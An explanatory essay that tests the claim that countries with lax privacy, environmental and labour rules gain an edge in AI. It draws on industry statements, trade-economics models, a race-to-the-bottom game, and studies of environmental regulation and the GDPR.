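# Do lax privacy, environmental and labour rules give countries an advantage in AI?

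## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Building and running an AI model takes data, electricity, labour and time, and a developer can often get more of each by imposing costs on people who are not party to the activity and are not compensated. Economists call these costs externalities. Governments differ in how much of this they allow. Since about 2017, investors, company executives and politicians have argued that countries that allow more will pull ahead in AI of those with stricter rules.

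A shop camera that recognises returning customers also records passers-by, who lose some privacy. A data centre that burns gas to make its own electricity exposes its neighbours to nitrogen oxides and fine soot. A driverless car on a public road exposes cyclists and other drivers to the errors of unfinished software. Labour fits the definition less neatly, because someone who labels violent images so that a model can learn to filter them out has signed a contract and earns a wage. Strictly, the externality is only the cost that falls on people outside the contract, such as a public clinic that treats the worker's trauma. But if the employer hid the risk, or the worker had no real power to refuse it, the wage did not pay for the harm, and it makes sense to count that harm too.

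Tolerance is a government's choice to let developers impose externalities, whether by having no rule, exempting developers from a rule, or leaving a rule unenforced. American privacy law is an example of a missing rule. In 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, described the United States as a global outlier for its lack of federal privacy protections. An example of an exemption is the "categorical exclusion", which lets a whole class of construction projects skip full environmental review. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked for more of these exclusions for AI infrastructure on federal land or with federal money (Lehane, 2025). The request covered only construction without a significant effect on the environment, so whether granting it would be tolerance depends on how carefully agencies define which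 projects qualify.

The rule gap is the difference in strictness between two jurisdictions, in the rules as written and as enforced. Comparing only statutes would miss differences in enforcement, which are the hardest part of the gap to see from abroad. China, for example, has passed a growing body of data protection law, but the specialists whom the AI Now Institute cites do not treat those laws as a guarantee of meaningful enforcement.

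The European Union has a reputation for strict rules. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires organisations to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and gives people rights over their data. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and places duties on the makers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The United States relies on existing laws and those of individual states. In September 2026 the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, urged other G20 governments to write new AI rules only for truly novel problems, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. China has built up a system of AI rules, assessments, filings and technical standards in stages as the technology developed, according to *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026).

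### How the claim developed

The claim was first made about data. In July 2017, a week after Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, the South China Morning Post's *China's AI industry has this one huge advantage over the US* pointed to China's 730 million internet users and to bike-sharing firms that learned riders' commuting habits by tracking them with GPS. Zhijin Xia, a partner at the venture capital firm Vertex, told the newspaper that data protection posed little policy risk for the foreseeable future. Alibaba, one of the companies whose stores of data the article praised, owns the newspaper.

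Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former president of Google China, made the best-known version of this claim in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He told WBUR (2018) that data was the new oil and that China would be "the new Saudi Arabia". That autumn, he suggested at New York University that China could overtake the United States in as few as two years, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*.

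Lee explained the mechanism in a McKinsey Global Institute interview, *Kai-Fu Lee's perspectives on two global leaders in artificial intelligence*. He said Chinese users would give up some privacy for convenience, which made data easier to collect. He described the Chinese government as "techno-utilitarian" because it allowed new technologies first and fixed problems as they arose, while Western countries wanted to settle questions of privacy, security and bias beforehand. For example, an American truckers' union could ask the president to slow down driverless trucks, but no such appeal would delay them in China. In his view, whoever launched earlier would collect data earlier, improve the software and catch up.

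Much of Lee's case has nothing to do with tolerance. His list also includes the size of the Chinese market and the subsidies that cities pay to AI companies, and Fortune (2018), reviewing the book, added a "hypercompetitive" business climate. Lee told the China-Britain Business Council that Tencent and Alibaba held over a hundred times more mobile payment data than PayPal, but that reflects how people in China pay for things at least as much as the law. Lee was also more cautious than the slogan suggests. In the McKinsey interview he expected American leadership in business AI to last five years or longer and put the contest over driverless vehicles and robots at 50-50.

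The technology then shifted to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Records of bicycle trips do little to teach these models to write. The economist Stephen Roach wrote in Project Syndicate in 2023 that China had long counted on abundant data and limited privacy protection, but that large language models benefit from the free flow of ideas, which put China's leaders in a dilemma.

By 2025 the claim had moved on to copyright, state legislation and electricity. In March, Lehane (2025) submitted OpenAI's proposals for the White House's AI plan and warned that China would benefit from "regulatory arbitrage", because American states were writing AI laws (he counted 781 bills) that are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. The phrase normally means moving an activity to where the rules are weaker, but Lehane used it for a rival that gains without moving.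 He also argued that Chinese developers probably had all the data already and would not respect foreign copyright, so copyright limits on training would bind only their competitors. He wrote that the race was "effectively over" if the Chinese had "unfettered access to data" and Americans lost fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission (quoted in the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025).

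Lehane turned to energy in his October letter, warning of an "electron gap" with China, which had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 in the United States. He wrote that America could not keep its lead while its ability to build power plants was "trapped in a regulatory chokehold". He asked for shorter deadlines under the Clean Water Act, a fast track for some air pollution permits and uniform national rules for backup generators at data centres.

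In early November Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* that "China is going to win the AI race". Accounts of his reasons differ. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reports that he pointed to "50 new regulations" that American states might produce, and to Chinese energy subsidies. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Nvidia CEO* cites low energy costs and less stringent regulation, while Nolan (2025), in *Is China about to win the AI race?*, mentions Western cynicism and export restrictions. Later the same day Huang said that China was "nanoseconds behind", and a week earlier he had called the United States "well ahead". He also had a commercial interest, because Washington was barring Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, a market he valued at $50 billion. His remark is therefore weak evidence about the effect of rules.

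In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the United States led by six to nine months and could lose that lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Other executives talked more about energy than rules. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted the United States to build energy and data centres faster (Open Magazine, *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout*). Elon Musk told the World Economic Forum that a shortage of electricity was holding back American AI, a problem China did not have (Rogelberg, 2026).

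By September the claim had reached President Trump, who played down the need for controls because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). One day earlier Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that the industry should slow down so that safety work could catch up, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly agreed. Someone can want both slower development of frontier AI and faster permits for power plants, but that makes it harder to argue that any rule that causes delay will let China win the race.

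### The objection that race talk serves the industry

The AI Now Institute holds that companies and security officials use the "AI race" to fend off regulation at home, and it lists many cases. Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the claim that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies", and that year he said that requiring consent for facial recognition risked "falling behind Chinese competitors". In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race in arguing against a proposed federal privacy law. Twelve former defence and intelligence officials signed a letter against antitrust bills, and *Politico* found that all of them had ties to organisations linked to or funded by the big technology companies.

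The list shows only that the claim deserves checking, since a self-interested argument can still be true. The AI Now Institute's factual point is stronger. It argues that talk of China as a place without rules is wrong and has encouraged a race to the bottom, in which jurisdictions weaken their rules for fear of losing business to each other. China had passed data protection laws and taken antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent, and Chinese citizens were contesting facial recognition in public spaces and housing. If that is right, the disadvantage from which American companies sought relief was smaller than they claimed.

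### Four links that need evidence

A national advantage is a lead in AI capability, cost or market share that a country's developers hold over foreign rivals for long enough to matter. For tolerance to produce one, four things must hold:

1. A rule gap exists between the country and its rivals.
2. The gap gives the country's developers more data, energy, labour or time.
3. The extra input makes their AI better or cheaper.
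4. The gain stays in the country and lasts.

The chain holds only if every link does. If each of its four links has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has only about a 24 per cent chance.

A country may have laxer rules than another on one kind of harm and equal or stricter rules on another. Carr argues that Western debate has "a China-shaped hole" in it, because American executives present China as the last country that needs to be brought under rules when it already has many. China has a general national privacy statute, and the United States does not. A claim that China is lax therefore needs to specify the harm and consider enforcement as well as the written rules.

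Time is the best-documented input that lax rules might provide. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington research institute, built a financial model of data centres and estimated that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. Energy prices and tax breaks mattered less than how quickly a site could get power, which casts doubt on the weight Huang put on Chinese energy subsidies. But projects wait for grid connections as well as permits, and shortening those waits need not harm anyone. Some delays are also physical. Yew and Wen (2026), in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race*, cite the International Energy Agency's estimate that transmission lines in advanced economies take four to eight years to build, and an engineer's complaint that the United States does not make enough transformers, a problem that weaker air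 pollution rules would not solve.

More of an input does not guarantee a better product, though Lee assumed that the more data a company collects, the better its algorithms become. That is plausible for a driverless truck, which learns from the roads it drives on, but much less so for a chatbot. The closest tests concern Chinese facial-recognition companies that gained access to government surveillance data.

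If a country does gain from lax rules, foreign rivals may share the benefit through spillover, the spread of knowledge or technology from the country that produced it to others. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarises an analysis based on the idea that Chinese advances depend so closely on American ones that stricter American rules would slow both countries. If so, China also gets some of the benefit of lax American rules. A lead as short as Sacks's six to nine months would have to be won again every year. Other gains cannot be carried abroad. Qiang Yang, a computer scientist in Hong Kong, said in 2017 that most data collected in China would be useless outside it, so the data would help a company mainly at home.

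### Two confusions to avoid

Tolerance is different from state investment and planning, but the electron gap combines them. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) attributes China's building speed to party leaders who set directives, order state banks to release capital and order factories to be built. Yew and Wen report that China's current five-year plan aims for two-thirds of new generating capacity to come from renewable sources. A state-financed wind farm does not need to poison its neighbours to produce power. Lehane's October letter also mixes the two, with tax credits, loans and a national reserve of raw materials alongside the quicker pollution permits. One way to separate them is to ask whether the advantage would survive if the government held developers to strict standards and kept spending the same money. If it would, tolerance did not cause it. The test will not settle some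 cases, such as when a state orders a dam and also refuses to compensate the people it displaces.

A firm's gain is also different from a nation's. A company that starts its turbines before it has a permit may overtake a domestic competitor that waited, while the country as a whole may be no further ahead of other countries. The gain also doesn't always go to the country that tolerates the harm. If a poor country leaves its data workers unprotected and their employer sells the labelled data to a laboratory in California, the United States gets the better model. Similarly, the Carnegie Endowment describes the Gulf states as courting developers with energy and capital, but a data centre there that trains an American company's models adds to the American lead.

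## Economic theory: when lax rules could pay

A company usually gains when it doesn't have to pay for harm it causes. Trade economists have long asked whether its country gains too, and Goldfarb and Trefler (2018) asked this about AI in *AI and International Trade*. They begin with a simple model of two industries, search engines and clothing. Scientists can work only on search engines, other workers can move between the two industries, and nobody emigrates. The country with more scientists exports more search services. A government that shuts out foreign search engines helps its scientists but can hurt its other workers and its consumers. Free trade is the best policy unless the industry has some feature that this model leaves out.

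Unusually high profits are one such feature. If a few firms earn them, a government can move some of the profits home by helping its own firms, an approach economists call strategic trade policy. Goldfarb and Trefler are wary of it because high profits attract new firms until the profits are gone, companies lobby for favours, and a foreign government may retaliate and leave both countries worse off.

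Data may keep the newcomers out, however. The accuracy of a prediction improves with the square root of the number of observations, so a company needs four times the data to halve its error. Google has used this point to argue that Microsoft, with billions of searches, has all the data it needs. Microsoft replies that many searches are so rare that it may see them only two or three times. Google therefore answers them better, Microsoft argues, which attracts more users and brings in still more data.

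### Whether the gains stay at home

Goldfarb and Trefler then describe an industry in which every firm becomes more productive as the industry grows. Firm *i* produces

qᵢ = Q^α F(Lᵢ, Kᵢ)

where Lᵢ is its labour and Kᵢ its capital. F has constant returns to scale, so a firm that doubles its labour and capital doubles F. Q is the output of the whole industry, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each firm benefits from the industry's size. The case for tolerance depends on whether Q means the industry in one country or in the world.

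Suppose two countries each produce 100, α is 0.2, and lax rules let firms in one country raise their output to 150. If Q is national output, productivity in the lax country rises by 8.4 per cent (1.5^0.2 = 1.084) and stays the same in the other country. The lax country's firms can then undercut foreign ones, sell more and become more productive again, until they hold the whole world market. If Q is world output, it rises from 200 to 250, and every firm in both countries becomes 4.6 per cent more productive. The lax country's firms still have cheaper data or power for as long as the rules differ, but their extra output does not widen their lead.

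Goldfarb and Trefler place AI somewhere between the two. Scientists publish their algorithms, and companies reverse-engineer each other's products. In the memory-chip industry of the 1980s, the economists Irwin and Klenow found benefits of this kind were entirely international. But AI researchers cluster in a few cities. Another study found that when a star scientist dies, progress in that scientist's field slows, which suggests some knowledge passes only between people who work together. Nobody had measured the balance for AI when Goldfarb and Trefler wrote.

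### Who pays for strict privacy law

Goldfarb and Trefler think lax privacy rules may help a country's own industry, just as lax labour or environmental rules may. AI needs data, and young firms usually grow first in their home market, so the rules there matter most to them. Privacy law could also help industry, because people may share more data with companies they trust. But the two economists judged that the evidence at the time, mostly from online advertising and health care, suggested that privacy law hurt industry overall.

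If AI firms earn high profits, or if knowledge stays local, each government has a reason to set laxer rules than the others. This may cause a race to the bottom. Goldfarb and Trefler cite studies that found such races in environmental policy and in the enforcement of labour law.

Goldfarb and Trefler think that strict privacy law mainly hampers domestic firms, whereas American trade negotiators at the time treated such laws abroad as disguised protection, meaning rules that claim to protect consumers but serve to keep foreign companies out. A Canadian start-up faces Canadian law in the market where it has to learn and grow, while an American competitor can learn at home under looser rules and meets Canadian law only in its Canadian business. Goldfarb and Trefler therefore expected that if Washington got Canada to weaken its law, American companies already operating there would gain at first,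 but Canadian industry would gain in the long run.

They don't extend this to every data rule. Requiring data to stay in the country can favour home firms, and so can giving only domestic companies access to government records. Their argument is also weaker where data from one country is of little use in another, as Qiang Yang said of most Chinese data.

### A race to the bottom in numbers

A game between two countries, with invented numbers, illustrates the logic of such a race. Their AI companies compete for total profits of 20. If both governments are strict or both are lax, each country's companies take 10. If only one government is lax, its companies take 15 and the other country's take 5. Lax rules also do harm worth 3 to the country's own residents, through lost privacy, dirty air or unsafe work, so a country that is lax while the other is strict ends up with 12.

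If the other government is strict, a government gets 12 by going lax and 10 by staying strict. If the other is lax, it gets 7 by going lax and 5 by staying strict. Each government therefore does better by going lax whatever the other does, so both end up with 7, though each would have had 10 if both had stayed strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither country gains an advantage over the other, and residents of both bear the harm.

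Now suppose that knowledge spills over, so that the strict country's firms copy much of what the lax country's firms learn, and a lone lax country earns a profit of only 11. After subtracting the harm of 3, it has 8, which is less than the 10 it would have had by staying strict. If its rival is lax, a country gets 9 by staying strict and 7 by relaxing its rules. Both governments therefore stay strict without a treaty. The threshold is a profit of 13 for a lone lax country, where the extra 3 it earns just offsets the harm.

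Governments may undercount the harm, because the people who suffer it may be poor, scattered or unaware of it, while the companies have lobbyists. Suppose that each government counts the harm as 0.5 instead of 3. With the same spillovers, going lax seems to bring a country 10.5 instead of 10 if its rival stays strict, and 9.5 instead of 9 if its rival is lax. Both therefore go lax, and each government believes that its country has lost 0.5 when it has lost 3.

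| Version of the game | Both strict | One lax (lax country, strict country) | Both lax | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillovers | 10, 10 | 12, 5 | 7, 7 | Both go lax |
| Spillovers | 10, 10 | 8, 9 | 7, 7 | Both stay strict |
| Spillovers, governments count 0.5 of the harm | 10, 10 | 10.5, 9 as counted | 9.5, 9.5 as counted; 7, 7 in fact | Both go lax |

In the game, laxity only moves profits from one country to the other. If it also created new profits, for example by letting companies bring useful products to market sooner, both countries could gain. If total profits rose above 26 when both were lax, each country would have more than 10 even after the harm. But that is an argument for lighter rules in general, and it would apply equally to a country with no rivals.

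As a remedy, Goldfarb and Trefler propose that governments harmonise their privacy rules. Trade agreements had done little to bring this about. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, for example, asked its members only to "endeavor" to exchange information about their privacy systems and to "explore" ways to make them compatible. Such wording generally has no force in trade law.

### The claim that strict rules can pay

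The game also assumes that a strict country gives something up. Porter and van der Linde (1995) disputed this for pollution in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*. They argued that well-designed environmental standards push firms to innovate, and that the innovation can repay part or even all of the cost of complying. Under this argument, known as the Porter hypothesis, a firm facing strict rules could end up ahead of foreign rivals facing looser ones.

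Porter and van der Linde argue that firms may not cut pollution even when it would be profitable, because managers have limited attention and poor information. A US Environmental Protection Agency programme urged volunteer companies to examine their use of electricity. Nearly 80 per cent of the lighting upgrades that followed paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not made them before.

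Pollution is also often wasted material. When regulators required Dow Chemical to close some wastewater ponds, the company spent $250,000 to redesign a process and saved $2.4 million a year. Raytheon's scientists at first thought they couldn't clean circuit boards without ozone-depleting chemicals, but they found a substitute that cost less to use and improved the boards.

Porter and van der Linde concede that examples, however many, cannot prove a general rule. They also attach conditions to their argument. Governments should set the goal and leave the method to industry, and a country gains from moving early only if others follow. American firms learned to clean up toxic waste sites because a federal law required it, but that skill earns little abroad if other countries have no similar law.

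Their critics thought the savings were tiny. The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* reports that the economists Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney replied by comparing the $102 billion the United States spent on pollution control in 1992 with estimated savings of less than $2 billion.

The hypothesis fits some of AI's externalities better than others. Porter and van der Linde had in mind waste such as a turbine burning more fuel than it needs, and a rule that pushed data centres towards more efficient equipment might save their owners money. But personal data is a raw material for AI developers, so a privacy rule takes away something useful to them, although it may also lead them to use data more efficiently.

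### What happened under environmental rules

Economists have tested both sides of this dispute for decades. Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, reviewed studies of firms and plants under stricter and looser rules, mostly in manufacturing. They found some support for pollution havens. Strict rules can reduce trade, jobs and productivity, but the losses are small, mostly short-lived and concentrated in a few energy-intensive industries. Strict rules also lead firms to develop cleaner technology. For example, companies in the EU's carbon market increased their low-carbon innovation by 30 per cent relative to a control group. But the resulting savings did not outweigh the cost of the rules to firms. No study had tested whether countries that adopted strict rules early gained in the long run.

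The size of the effects matters more than their direction. A study of 42 countries found that when the energy price gap between two trading partners widened by 10 per cent, imports rose by 0.2 per cent. Such gaps explained only 0.01 per cent of the variation in trade. In the largest study of American factories, productivity at polluting plants fell by 4.8 per cent in counties with strict air-quality rules, almost all of it in the first year. Transport costs, skilled workers and closeness to customers and suppliers mattered more to where companies invested.

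Averages can hide industries that are sensitive to costs. In American primary metals, a 10 per cent rise in the price of electricity was associated with a 16.5 per cent fall in employment. Data centres also use a lot of electricity, but the Carnegie Endowment found that delay costs them more than energy prices do, which suggests that they respond less to price than smelters do. Enforcement also matters. One study found that American multinationals produced more in countries that enforced environmental rules weakly, and that weak enforcement attracted them more than weak rules did.

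Dechezleprêtre and Sato offer two explanations for why the effects look so small when companies and politicians worry so much about them. One is that companies exaggerate the threat to win weaker rules. Porter and van der Linde give an example from pulp and paper, where the industry predicted compliance costs of $16.40 a ton and the actual cost was $4.00 to $5.50. The other is that governments set loose rules wherever strict ones would drive industry away. If so, researchers see few companies leave because the loose rules keep them there, and the small effects are weak evidence of what strict rules would do.

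Timing also limits the comparison with AI. A paper mill can absorb a loss of productivity that fades after a year or two, but a temporary loss could do more damage to an AI company, which may lose its customers to a competitor if it falls a year behind.

### Mutually assured deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, has made the fullest case against lax rules as a strategy for the AI race. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight in order to win. He argues that this makes sense only if three premises are true:

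1. A burst of deregulated speed produces a durable lead.
2. Rules slow developers down enough to matter.
3. Reaching the frontier first adds more to a country's security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri confusingly uses the name "low drag" for the premise that rules greatly reduce speed. He rejects all three premises.

Abiri cites how fast China caught up as evidence against a durable lead. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much compute and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri credits falling costs, the open release of many models, and researchers who move between employers and countries.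 He also points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that matched an OpenAI model despite American restrictions on the chips it could buy.

Evidence from 2026 confirms that rivals catch up quickly, but the American lead has not disappeared. In May Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot released an open-weight model called Kimi K3. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the commentator scaling01 (2026). Ten weeks earlier, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios'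 *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

Analysts disagree about how close Chinese models are to American ones in coding, one of the most valuable uses of AI. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Gradient Flow's *China's AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* describes the American lead in coding agents as large and apparently not shrinking, and attributes this partly to China's shortage of chips. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind the best American models. American laboratories also had stronger models that they had not released, so public tests understate their lead.

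Lags measured in months are rough estimates. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* describes a common method, which is to pick a benchmark score and count the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The method works only if every major model has been tested on every benchmark, which is seldom true. A gap between open and closed models is also only a stand-in for a gap between countries.

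A small lead can last. If lax rules let a country's developers gain two months on their rivals every year, and the rivals close half of any gap every year, the gap settles at four months, where the yearly gain equals the yearly loss. It fades if the rivals relax their rules too. So Abiri is right that deregulation is unlikely to produce a lead that nobody can overtake, but a government that stayed laxer than its rivals might keep a small one. He accepts that the sacrifice could be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, and the same would be true if four months did.

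Abiri is less convincing on whether rules slow developers down. British financial regulators run a "sandbox" in which selected firms test new products under supervision. He reports that it cut the time to authorisation by 40 per cent and that firms that completed the tests received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But stronger firms may be more likely to get in and to finish. He also notes that the median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. This shows that a better-run regulator works faster, but drug companies still wait most of a year.

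To show that China is no "wild west", Abiri reports that a mandatory security assessment held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months. The example also counts against him, because that delay is longer than the average lag that Epoch AI measured. Most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once developers had standard paperwork to follow, so much of the delay came from how officials ran the system. Abiri calls environmental regulation perhaps his strongest evidence that strict rules need not reduce competitiveness. Dechezleprêtre and Sato's review also found that the costs are small, but it found no evidence that the resulting innovation offsets them.

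On security, Abiri argues that a country that drops its safeguards to arrive first also spreads dangerous tools. He expects propaganda and hacking in the near term, then help with biological weapons, and eventually systems that nobody can control. Much of this harm would cross borders. To add this to the two-country game, suppose each country's laxity harms the other by 2, on top of the harm of 3 to its own residents. When both are lax, each ends with 5 instead of the 7 it would have without spillovers. Each government still does better by going lax, because being strict at home does not stop the harm from abroad. Against a lax rival, a strict country ends with only 3.

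Fast diffusion weakens both this part of his argument and the case for racing. If Chinese developers release open-weight models only months behind the frontier, safeguards on American models keep a dangerous capability out of hostile hands for only those months, unless other governments also act. Rules that protect the target, such as a requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA, would be useful for longer. The security argument also applies mainly to the most capable models. Letting a data centre run dirty turbines or an employer underpay its data labellers does not arm an enemy, so the argument gives governments little reason to be either strict or lax about those harms.

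## Natural experiments: what privacy law did to firms

Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that environmental rules cost most industries little. Privacy law offers a closer test for AI because it restricts the personal data that many AI products are made from. The GDPR began to apply to more than 20 million firms in May 2018, but not to American firms that served only Americans. Economists treat this as a natural experiment, in which a change of law affects one group but not a similar one.

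Nearly all of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that European firms stored an average of 100 terabytes each before a privacy law and 130 two years later, while similar American firms, which the law did not cover, went from 120 to 170. The Europeans added 30 terabytes and the Americans added 50, so the law's estimated effect is a reduction of 20 terabytes. On this estimate, European firms would have reached 150 without the law, so they store about 13 per cent less than they otherwise would. A before-and-after comparison of European firms alone would instead suggest that the law increased storage. The Americans' higher starting point does not affect the estimate, because the method compares changes rather than levels.

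The method assumes that both groups would have grown by the same amount without the law. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel before the law, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it. If a boom unrelated to privacy added 15 terabytes to American firms alone, the law's true effect is only 5 terabytes. This matters for almost every study of the GDPR, because American investment in AI began to accelerate in the year the law took effect.

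### Advertising and tracking

The best-known estimate concerns EU rules, older than the GDPR, that restricted how advertisers could track people on the web. In *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker (2011) analysed 3.3 million survey responses from about 9,600 banner campaigns. In each campaign, people were randomly chosen to see the banner or not, and then said how likely they were to buy the product. After the rules took effect, banners in Europe became about 65 per cent less effective at raising the intention to buy, relative to banners elsewhere.

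The loss was larger on general sites such as news pages, where advertisers can't guess what readers want from the subject of the site, as they can on a site about cars. The study measured stated intentions, not purchases. Banner ads change few people's minds to begin with, so the 65 per cent loss is a large share of a small effect.

The GDPR reduced online tracking less than many expected. In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review published in February 2026, Martin and von Grafenstein report that third-party cookies per visitor on European news sites fell from about 87 just before the law to 32 just after, then rose to 58. Several studies put the loss of website visits and online revenue at between 5 and 15 per cent, although some of the missing visitors may have refused tracking and so gone uncounted. Martin and von Grafenstein think that regulators limited the damage by letting companies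 design consent banners that push people to agree. If so, the law's effect looks mild partly because regulators were tolerant, and stricter enforcement would cost firms more.

### Cloud records before and after the GDPR

The broadest evidence on firms outside advertising comes from cloud computing, in which companies rent storage and processing power over the internet. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses monthly records from a large, unnamed cloud provider, which show how much data each customer stored and how much processing it bought from 2015 to 2021. The main sample has about 37,000 firms that used data centres only in Europe or only in the United States, so the GDPR covered the first group but not the second. The paper compares firms in the same industry that had similar cloud use before the law, and its main comparison ends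 in March 2020 to exclude the pandemic.

Storage and processing followed parallel trends in the two groups until the GDPR took effect, and then the Europeans fell behind. In the first year they stored 12.9 per cent less data than the American trend implied and processed 7.8 per cent less. In the second year they stored 25.7 per cent less and processed 15.4 per cent less. (These are differences in logarithms, which slightly exaggerate large gaps, so a figure of 25.7 per cent corresponds to a gap of about 23 per cent.) The firms did not necessarily delete any data. European demand for cloud services quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, according to Martin and von Grafenstein, but American demand grew faster.

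Demirer and colleagues estimated how much the GDPR raised firms' data costs, which the fall in storage alone does not show. They modelled data and processing as two inputs that a firm combines to produce useful information. Price changes before the GDPR showed that when data becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to processing, firms reduce their ratio of data to processing by only 3 to 4 per cent. After the GDPR, European firms moved away from storage by more than prices could explain. The economists calculated that a hidden surcharge on data averaging 22.4 per cent would have caused the same shift. The surcharge represents costs such as tighter security, record-keeping and the risk of fines.

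The cost increase shrinks at each further step. Data makes up only 23 per cent of the cost of producing information, and processing makes up the rest, so information became 3.9 per cent more expensive. Information is also a small part of what most firms spend. In software, it accounts for about 11.8 per cent of costs and became 5.3 per cent more expensive, which raised production costs by roughly 0.6 per cent. The increase was 0.16 per cent in other services and 0.08 per cent in manufacturing. The added cost comes to €18.1 billion a year, excluding fixed costs such as hiring a data protection officer and any innovation the law prevented.

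The cost figures have changed between versions of the paper. Demirer and colleagues put the average surcharge at 20 per cent in February 2024, and in a later abstract they put the rise in production costs at 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. Their February 2026 revision raised these figures to 22.4 per cent and 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The surcharge for software firms rose from 24 to 28.1 per cent, and for manufacturers it fell from 18 to 15.3 per cent. The drops in storage and processing stayed at 26 and 15 per cent. They come directly from the records, whereas the cost figures depend on the model.

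Martin and von Grafenstein reject the cost estimate altogether. They point out that the GDPR regulates the processing of data as well as its storage, so a shift from one to the other cannot be used to measure how much the law raised the cost of data. They also doubt that the GDPR caused the fall in storage. Manufacturers cut storage most, by 40 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in software and 18 per cent in other services, though manufacturers have no obvious reason to hold more personal data than other firms. Demirer and colleagues reply that manufacturers may find data easier to give up because it matters less to what they make.

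The AI boom is the more serious rival explanation. American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while European investment stagnated, and AI uses a lot of cloud capacity, so the boom could account for the 15 terabytes in the example. But it should have raised American processing at least as much as American storage, and the gap grew more in storage. The GDPR therefore probably explains part of the difference, but the records are not enough to determine how much.

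In the same data, storage fell a further 6.3 percentage points in countries with stricter data protection regulators. This is only weak evidence about the effect of enforcement, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero and the ranking of regulators comes from a 2008 survey of how strict firms believed them to be.

### Apps, venture capital and new products

Studies of start-ups report much larger effects than 0.6 per cent. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's Play Store left around the time the GDPR took effect, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. They attributed both changes to the law.

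Martin and von Grafenstein relay strong objections to the claim that European privacy law drove a third of apps off Google's Play Store. Google had changed its review process and was purging low-quality apps at the time. Apple's App Store had no similar exodus, although the same law covered its developers. Europe also brings in less than 18 per cent of the Play Store's app revenue, so it is hard to see why a European law would make so many apps disappear. The study is therefore weak evidence that privacy law destroys new products on that scale.

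The evidence on venture capital is better. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared deals in the EU with deals in the United States and elsewhere. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, this and two related papers found that the monthly number of EU deals fell by 22 to 25 per cent relative to the American trend, and that the average deal shrank by as much as 33.8 per cent. Young companies that relied on data lost the most investment, and American investors accounted for most of the decline.

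Total venture investment in the EU still grew until 2021, so the law at most slowed its growth. American investors may also have stayed away because AI was booming at home. If the GDPR did drive them away, European start-ups lost contacts and advice as well as money. That loss could matter more to an AI company than more expensive data.

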